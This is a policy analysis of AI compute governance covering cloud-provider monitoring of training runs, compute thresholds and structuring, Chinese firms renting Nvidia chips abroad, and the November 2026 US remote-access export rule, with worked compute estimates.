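The table omits the most important facts for a regulator. A provider normally can't see which model a customer is training, on what data or for what purpose. It can ask the customer, but has few ways to check the answer. It also can't see work the customer does on its own hardware or with another provider.

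Traffic patterns give some indication of whether chips are training a model or serving users. According to Heim and Egan, during training many chips exchange data with one another in a regular pattern and send little traffic outside. A model that serves users sends small amounts of data to many outside addresses, and often does less at night. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

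Software can use such data to sort jobs automatically. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, based on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, that identified which of ten model designs a job used with an accuracy of 95%. They warn that the test conditions were unusually tidy and that a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. If a provider screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable training runs, a 5% error rate would mean correctly flagging nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flagging about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers compare the software's result with the customer's description of the job and have staff follow up doubtful cases.

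The traffic test has also become less informative since these proposals appeared, because the generators used in reinforcement learning look much like machines that serve users. A provider that looks only for the classic training pattern could miss most of the compute in a run like INTELLECT-2's.

Confidential computing might eventually fill some of the gaps in monitoring. Recent chips, including the H100, can run a job in a sealed environment that hides its code and data even from the provider. The same hardware can produce a signed statement about the job, such as that it did not use a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues note that nobody had fully tested such statements in commercial use. Until they work, the sealed environment mainly reduces what a provider can see.

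### Estimating a run from billing records

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from the bill:

compute ≈ number of chips × seconds rented × peak speed × utilization

A customer who rents 8,000 H100s for 90 days gets 17.3 million chip-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, they perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the EU threshold.

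The provider had to guess the utilization, and it doesn't know how much of the compute went into one model. Egan and Heim note that the total used in developing a model can be two to four times the compute of the actual training run, because developers also pay for experiments and earlier versions. The estimate changes a lot with these assumptions:

| Assumption | Compute in the largest run |
|---|---|
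| Every chip at peak speed throughout | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% utilization, all for one run | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% utilization, all for one run | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% utilization, half for the final run | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% utilization, a quarter for the final run | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first row is an upper limit that no real run reaches, and it would double with 8-bit numbers. The other rows differ by a factor of nearly seven, and the EU threshold lies between the last two. The provider could safely say that this customer did not reach California's threshold on these machines, but could not say whether it reached the EU threshold.

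Estimating training compute from billed GPU-hours works well when the bill covers only one training run. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, that gives 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20% above the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implied by the model's size and the amount of training text. The same calculation greatly overestimates the compute for INTELLECT-3, because its GPUs spent much of their time generating text.

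Measurements can replace the guess about utilization, and the most direct ones come from the chips' own counters. Power readings are easier to get but less accurate, because power use does not rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic the chips do. Neither shows how many models the customer trained. A provider can therefore use bills to decide which customers to question, but a bill is weak evidence that a customer has broken a law.

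### The US rule proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a rule based on part of this thinking on 29 January 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes two main duties: US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify foreign customers' identities, and report when those customers used their services to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could grant exemptions, or restrict customers from particular countries.

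According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the reporting duty covered foreign customers' transactions that might produce a large AI model capable of helping with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Morrison Foerster, another law firm, says in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that this could include every sufficiently large model. The Secretary would set the technical definition later. Providers would have one year after the rule became final to set up an identification programme, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The government could bring civil or criminal cases against violators. As written, the rule did not cover providers outside the United States (Mondaq, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI and US IaaS*).

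Few customers would ever train a model large enough to report, but the identity checks applied to all foreign customers, including those who rented a single small server. This breadth was the main target of criticism. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, had objected to such checks in 2023. Heim and colleagues summarise the complaints as being that the checks are ineffective against cyber threats, harm privacy and make US providers less competitive. Morrison Foerster describes the compliance requirements as significant.

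Unlike the proposed rule, the one Heim and colleagues wanted would have checked only customers with very large amounts of compute, and would have included American ones. Under Executive Order 14110, US developers reported their own large runs, and nobody was required to check those reports against a provider's records. The order and the proposed rule also gave the government no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. It could restrict access only in response to malicious cyber activity.

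The 2024 proposal appears to have stalled. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected a final rule before the end of 2024, but none appeared that year. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks did not depend on that order, because they go back to one he had signed in 2021. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still treats know-your-customer rules as something that both administrations have proposed, and calls the lack of cloud oversight a "glaring gap".

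### Dividing a run to stay below a threshold

Any reporting threshold gives some customers a reason to stay below it. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000, some customers broke theirs into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Compute structuring means dividing a workload among accounts, providers or sites so that no part reaches a threshold.

A provider has a fair chance of noticing structuring, or splitting up a training run to avoid oversight, among its own accounts, especially if it knows their beneficial owners. If the work is spread over several providers, none of them sees the total. Kryś and colleagues judge that low-communication training makes structuring much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also think work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

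Heim and colleagues were more optimistic. They argued that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest existing models, a developer would have to split a next-generation training run across more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies can supply enough chips. This argument depends on the threshold rising as the largest training runs grow. Grok 4 used about five times the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Executive Order 14110, so a developer can now exceed that threshold without training a next-generation model. Modelling by Rahman (2026) also suggests that thresholds based on cluster size alone may not be enough.

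Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed and decentralised training, which policy discussions often confuse. Both take place across many sites. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates all the sites, as when a large company uses several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and no central body is in charge. They count INTELLECT-1 as decentralised, but add that no training system is fully decentralised yet. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI organised Covenant-72B.

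A company that structures its compute is a single customer posing as several, so ownership checks on customers can in principle link them. In a community-run project, the contributors really are separate customers, and each may use only a small amount of compute. Identifying each of them better would not show how much compute the project uses in total. A government would have to approach the organiser or the shared services that the project relies on, such as the Cloudflare storage that Covenant-72B used for every exchange. Kryś and colleagues worry about future networks with no organiser and no obvious way to shut the training down.

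### Records from other sources

The most direct response to structuring is to combine records from different providers. Competitors may be reluctant to show each other their customer lists, and US competition law may forbid it. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Alternatively, each provider could report only to the government. Heim and Egan recommend that providers share information on customers who are approaching the threshold, and that the government collect regional totals for smaller users every six months. There is a legal precedent for sharing between competitors, since US competition authorities have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause problems.

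Combining providers' records would help more than any other addition discussed here, because a single provider can never know how much computing a customer rents elsewhere. This works only if providers identify customers in the same way and keep records of use well below the reporting threshold. Even then, the records would show only a customer's total use, so it would still be uncertain how much went into one model.

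A chip registry would record each sale and transfer of advanced AI chips. Heim and colleagues suggest using it to check the providers themselves, since a government could compare the chips a company had bought with the clusters it declared. It would also reveal small providers, and developers who own their hardware and have no outside provider to monitor them. However, the registry would list a chip's owner, who may have rented the chip to someone else. It would also have to track a very large number of chips, and a training run at the EU threshold needs only a tiny share of them.

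Location verification would help keep a registry accurate. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could expose a chip smuggled to another continent. It would not detect a customer using the chip remotely, because the chip stays at its registered location.

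Employees can know what the meters don't show, including which model their company is training and why. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for employees who report violations, like those the US introduced for reporting money laundering. Heim and colleagues think whistleblowers would be particularly useful where the provider and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties, because both then gain if the provider files a false report. A reward would probably attract few reports unless the law also protected employees from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements.

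### Objections on privacy, cost and competition

Heim and colleagues respond to privacy concerns by arguing that the scheme would mostly use data that providers already have, and would apply to a few large companies. European data protection law mainly protects individuals and places fewer limits on information about companies. But this only partly answers the concerns, because Egan and Heim's list of possible checks includes the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of beneficial owners, who are individuals. European courts have also struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. As a possible compromise, a provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government could then share some of the information.

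The cost of checking customers looks small at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If a thorough investigation cost $100,000, it would add less than 0.1% to a $140 million training run. It would add about 0.7% to a run at the EU threshold, which is still modest. Critics can point to banking, where financial-crime compliance cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022, but Heim and Egan answer that banks have to check every customer, whereas a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect very few. The cost of running such a scheme could be harder on small providers, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it might strengthen the largest ones.

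Displacement is a more serious problem. If only US providers have to report, customers may move to foreign ones, and US companies may transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. The US would then lose both business and information. Heim and Egan expect data laws and the shorter delays of nearby data centres to keep many customers in the short term. But delay matters mainly when a model is serving users. A training run can be far from the developer, so the customers who are easiest to keep may not be the ones the scheme is meant to monitor.

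As a longer-term response, both papers propose international agreement through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. The United States and its allies could also supply advanced chips only to countries that adopted similar oversight. Heim and colleagues warn that this restriction could damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in making chips.

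The smaller a training run, the easier it would be for the customer to avoid one country's reporting duties by renting in another. The few companies that can fill the largest orders are American, but a customer with a run near the European threshold can choose among many providers and countries.

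## Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese technology companies already rent large amounts of computing power abroad. US rules stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips, but those rules controlled where sellers shipped the chips, not who used them over the internet. Nvidia and its customers therefore treated renting them abroad as legal, at least until the US rule of November 2026 (covered in the next section). Many of the rental providers are "neoclouds", young companies that buy Nvidia chips mainly to rent them out.

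Company filings back up two of the deals below. Most of the other figures come from journalists' unnamed sources.

### ByteDance

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes the best-documented case. Filings show that Nscale, a British AI cloud provider, rented more than 2,000 B200s in Norway to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale does not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US share sale.

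ByteDance's dealings with Oracle are probably much larger but less certain. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (2025), Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis say they believe ByteDance is Oracle's largest GPU customer. They expected the two companies' biggest shared site, in the Singapore–Johor–Batam area, to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, but they give no chip count. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Oracle would be the only tenant of a site of at least 120 megawatts on the Indonesian island of Batam. The landlord is DayOne, whose largest customer is ByteDance.

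Outsiders can measure such sites more easily than they can identify their users. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that one DayOne campus in Johor, Malaysia, had the equivalent of 584,000 H100s in October 2026. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported a third arrangement. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s that Aolani Cloud, a neocloud, would own and operate in Malaysia. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 in Indonesia. Aolani had leased H100s to ByteDance since February 2025, but its existing hardware was worth only about $100 million, compared with $2.5 billion for the new cluster.

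The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide, which suggests it planned to use them for both training and inference (running finished models). Nvidia said on the record that the export rules allow such clouds "by design", and Aolani said its customers do not own the chips. These replies are stronger evidence that the arrangement exists than of the exact number of chips involved.

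### Alibaba, Tencent and INF Tech

TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on chips from the A100 and H100 families in Southeast Asian data centres run by non-Chinese companies. It gives no chip count, so the public evidence about Alibaba is more about the practice of renting chips abroad than about its scale.

According to another Wall Street Journal report, cited in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science.

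Tencent reportedly rents from Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services. The Financial Times found some of the contract terms, which appear in ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. A $406 million contract covers 5,000 B200s near Osaka. An $800 million contract covers a site in Sydney, starting with 10,000 B300s, and lasts five years with an option for two more. Datasection mentions only a "large customer", and it was unnamed sources who identified Tencent. (Tan counts all 15,000 chips as B200s.)

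AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a later Financial Times report, also based on unnamed sources, that Tencent will get 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia.

### Moonshot

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had acquired servers with GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) says Moonshot did not comment at the time. "Acquired" could mean that Moonshot rented the servers or bought them.

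Infobae also relays a CNBC report, based on four unnamed sources, that Moonshot looked for Blackwell chips in Europe in groups of 8,000 or more. Two sources said it mainly wanted them for inference, while another knew of interest in training clusters. None said Moonshot had signed a deal.

Documents filed with Chinese regulators provide firmer evidence of a smaller deal. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* reports that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, or 256 chips at the usual eight per server. The contracts valued each server at about 4.5 times the US price. They are weak evidence of renting abroad, because The Standard doesn't say where the servers are and the high price could also mean they were smuggled into China.

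Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* relays a report that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing Kimi K3. That would mean no single provider saw all of Moonshot's compute. Each training run may still have used only one provider, since development includes experiments as well as the final run.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore neocloud Megaspeed rents chips to Chinese companies, and US investigators suspect it of sending chips into China. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* says Megaspeed offers Nvidia's GB200 systems at several sites in Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and that Alibaba subsidiaries lent the company money in June 2024. Neither article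 says how many chips Alibaba rents or whether it uses them for training.

The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed over chip exports. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* reports that the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix the permit needed to re-export AI chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

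The claims about where the chips went are still unproven. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, an article about a former Megaspeed executive, cites trade data showing that Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips went on to China. Indonesian police reportedly found empty racks at another Megaspeed subsidiary. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion.

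### Dedicated clusters, not hourly machines

Most of these deals belong to the contracted-cluster tier, and none of the large ones used ordinary machines hired by the hour. The customers get thousands of chips at one site, often for years, and in Osaka Tencent is reportedly the only user. According to Tan, many of the contracts in Southeast Asia last five to seven years, while Ontiveros and colleagues say neocloud contracts often last two or three, with five at the upper end. Moonshot signed contracts for its 32 servers, although that number would fit in one of AWS's self-service reservations.

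ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway are the best-supported count from which to estimate training compute. National Law Review lists the B200's TPP as 36,000. Dividing by 16 bits gives 2,250 trillion operations a second, or 900 trillion at 40% utilization. Over 90 days:

2,000 × 9 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU threshold. The result would be slightly below it, at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the 540 trillion operations a second implied for the B200s that trained Covenant-72B. The filings show that ByteDance had access to the chips, but not that it used them all for one training run.

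The table shows the same calculation for the other reported counts. It treats the B300 and GB300 like the B200 because their 16-bit speeds are about the same.

| Customer and place | Chips | Reported use | Evidence | Possible training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | over 2,000 B200 | not established | company filings | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200, planned | research and serving users | unnamed sources, with comments from Nvidia and Aolani | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
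| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | training | press report | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 B200 | not established | contract terms, with unnamed sources for the customer | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tencent, Sydney | 10,000 B300, planned | not established | contract terms, with unnamed sources for the customer | 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300, planned | not established | unnamed sources | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
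| Moonshot, Europe | 8,000 or more, under discussion | mainly inference | unnamed sources, no known deal | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Moonshot, place not given | 256 B300 | not established | filed contracts | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The chips would indeed need about seven years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. But they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in under three weeks, so a cluster of this size is not trivial. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster could match Grok 4's compute in about six months.

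The contracted tier therefore matters most for frontier training, but not all of its sellers are giant American companies. Aolani was founded only in late 2023, and Datasection recently changed its line of business. A monitoring scheme limited to the largest cloud providers would miss both. Nvidia is better placed to find them because it checks its cloud partners before they can receive its chips.

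### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Estimates of the total use H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million, including chips abroad:

| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
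| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

By these figures, remote access makes up 36% of the total and adds 56% to what China has at home. The total is about 1.6 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The remote figure is the least certain of the four. It comes from a simulation that adds up suspected clusters and allows for undiscovered ones, and its biggest variable is the Oracle–ByteDance site in Johor. A companion article on ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies need and also got about 2.8 million. This supports the total but doesn't show how much of it they rent.

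*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) uses reported rentals to estimate that China rents about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and suggests that this could increase its compute by over 60%. That percentage implies that at most about 1.1 million H100-equivalents are in China, well below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million. King's upper bound of 9 million is the amount available for anyone to rent, so it is not a likely figure for China's rentals. The amount in China is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled compute alone at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

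ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency. This seems mistaken if the chips are in a single large cluster, because the developer can be far away from it. Latency would be a problem only if a company tried to spread one tightly coupled run across distant sites.

### Loophole or leverage

Critics say it makes no sense to forbid selling a chip to a customer but let the same customer use it remotely. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, called such access "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Tan adds that rental weakens the US in negotiations, because permission to buy chips is worth less to China if its companies can already rent better ones. If the estimates above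 are roughly right, the scale of rental supports the critics, because Chinese companies rent more compute abroad than they have bought legally from foreign chipmakers.

The case for allowing rental is that the hardware stays outside China, where the US can still act against it. Tan explains that Washington could quickly cut off access to rented chips if Chinese AI became more threatening, but could do so only once. Acting early would use up that leverage and encourage China to develop its own chips faster. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. Renting from American cloud providers may also let US intelligence agencies learn what Chinese developers are doing.

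The contracts support the claim that access can end, and customers and sellers evidently took that risk seriously. Datasection can cancel its agreements if US rules change. One of CNBC's sources said a proposal to Moonshot would have required it to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, and CNBC explains that neoclouds and their lenders want protection against a future ban. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a report, from three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity before Washington tightened its rules.

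The claim that the US can observe what happens on rented chips is weaker. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because the US can collect less intelligence there. King knows of no provider that tells the US government how much compute its Chinese customers use. Nvidia has begun to address this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia's cloud partners must now join a chip-tracking system and provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients. If Nvidia measured that share by revenue, Nscale would not have met the requirement in 2025.

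The threat of cutting off access also weakens with every completed run, because the customer keeps the trained model. It works only if the chips stay where the seller says they are. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, some of the chips that were supposedly for rent in Southeast Asia are now in China, where changing a cloud contract would not stop anyone from using them.

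## The United States remote access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, published a rule on renting out chips abroad. The rule took effect the same day and requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre rents computing power equivalent to more than about 758 H100s to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

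### Computing power as a service

Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that for nearly twenty years BIS advised companies that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. Export controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge, whereas a cloud customer gets the results of a calculation and the chip stays where it is. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

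The chip rule of October 2023 made the legal position less certain. It restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the rule left unclear whether chips that a Malaysian company bought and rented to a Chinese customer were "for" that customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), renting appeared to be legal, and data centres went up in neighbouring countries to supply the Chinese market.

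BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt with cloud training more directly. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Data-centre operators could apply for a special approval instead of individual licences. BIS's conditions barred approved operators from training a model of that size as a cloud service for a company from outside a list of favoured countries, but let them fine-tune such a model using no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training. These conditions depended on the size of the training run, whereas the 2026 rule depends on the amount of hardware.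 They had little effect, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

In January 2026 the Trump administration made it legally possible to sell some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China itself. BIS, which had been refusing such licences, began to judge applications case by case. One condition is that the buyer must screen its own customers so that no prohibited party, such as one with ties to a foreign military, can use the chips over the internet, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The terms in the Federal Register also cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. They apply to chips inside China and don't affect what a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing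 Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips they want.

Congress has considered settling the question by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate foreign users' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, but WilmerHale still described the act as "proposed" on 18 November. The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

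### Who needs a licence

The new rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules referred to artificial intelligence.

A supplier needs a licence if all of the following are true:

- It is sending advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States.
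- The data centre provides, or will provide, covered companies with access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability.

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The rule refers to companies in the plural, so the limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's covered customers combined.

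A chip can come under the rule without moving. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has served only local companies and then rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires the owner or operator to have a licence. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. Anyone who ships chips without a licence must also give the recipient a detailed notice warning that such a change would require one.

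Two common ways around export controls do not work here. Foreign products that contain only a small share of US parts are often exempt from US rules, but a foreign-made server with a covered US chip is not. The limit also applies to some intermediaries. According to the rule's preamble, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it covers a customer from another country that is training models for a covered company or providing models to one. Read literally, "providing" is very broad, and might include a European developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells a Chinese manufacturer access to its model. It is also unclear whether releasing an open model that Chinese companies can download counts as providing it.

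To show that it does not know of a prohibited use, a supplier must collect the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. These checks must establish whether people or companies in an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to examine their largest customers and report to the government. Under the new rule, the hardware seller also has to examine its customer's customers, but most of the information stays in company files.

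### Existing services, recommender systems and five countries

Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", in the words of the rule. (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* gives 90 days as the delay before the rule takes effect, but the rule was already in force.) Applying for a licence is apparently not enough, so the outcome depends partly on how quickly BIS decides. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. One hard case is a cluster that a customer had contracted for but not yet started using on 19 November, as may be true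 of some of Tencent's reported deals.

The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A typical example is software that chooses a user's next video, so the exception could matter a good deal to ByteDance. The system must do nothing else, and it can't generate text, images, video or software, or incorporate a model that does. Companies that rely on the exception must report the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks they performed. But a provider usually can't see which model a customer is running, as Heim and colleagues found. A customer could move from recommending videos to training a language model on the same chips, and the provider might have only the customer's word that this hadn't happened.

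The rule also requires a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the US government thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass chips on to China. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then send BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports cover the parties and their parents, the destination, further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Holland & Knight describe a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

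As an American company, Oracle should not need the country licence for the site it shares with ByteDance in the Singapore–Johor–Batam area, but the 12,000,000 limit still applies there. The reported deals in Norway, Japan and Australia are outside the five countries, so the worldwide limit is the main new restriction on them.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the number of chips at the limit is:

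12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

If each sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days:

758 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a fortieth of California's 10^26. The same chips would need a little over a year to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months and Covenant-72B's in under three weeks.

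The table uses National Law Review's TPP figures. Its calculations for the newer chips assume 900 trillion useful operations a second per chip, which is 40% of their 16-bit peak.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Eight-chip servers | Possible training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
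| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The B300 gets its higher TPP from faster 4-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit speed is about the same as the B200's, so a developer who trains in 16 bits gets about a third less speed from B300s than from B200s with the same total TPP.

The limit is low compared with earlier ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, whereas 95 H100 servers draw about one megawatt before cooling. The threshold in Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster was about 130 times higher than the new limit.

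A customer can exceed the threshold without negotiating a contract. One AWS reservation of 64 servers stays below it with H100s, at 8.1 million TPP, but exceeds it with B200s, at 18.4 million. Most of the known rentals are far above the threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total six times the threshold, and even Moonshot's 256 B300s, the smallest deal with a reported chip count, exceed it at 13.8 million.

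TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use at once, not how long they use it. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a week gets about as much computing as one that rents 758 for 90 days, but only the first is far above the limit. A company that rents 757 H100s stays below the limit no matter how long it keeps them, and would perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

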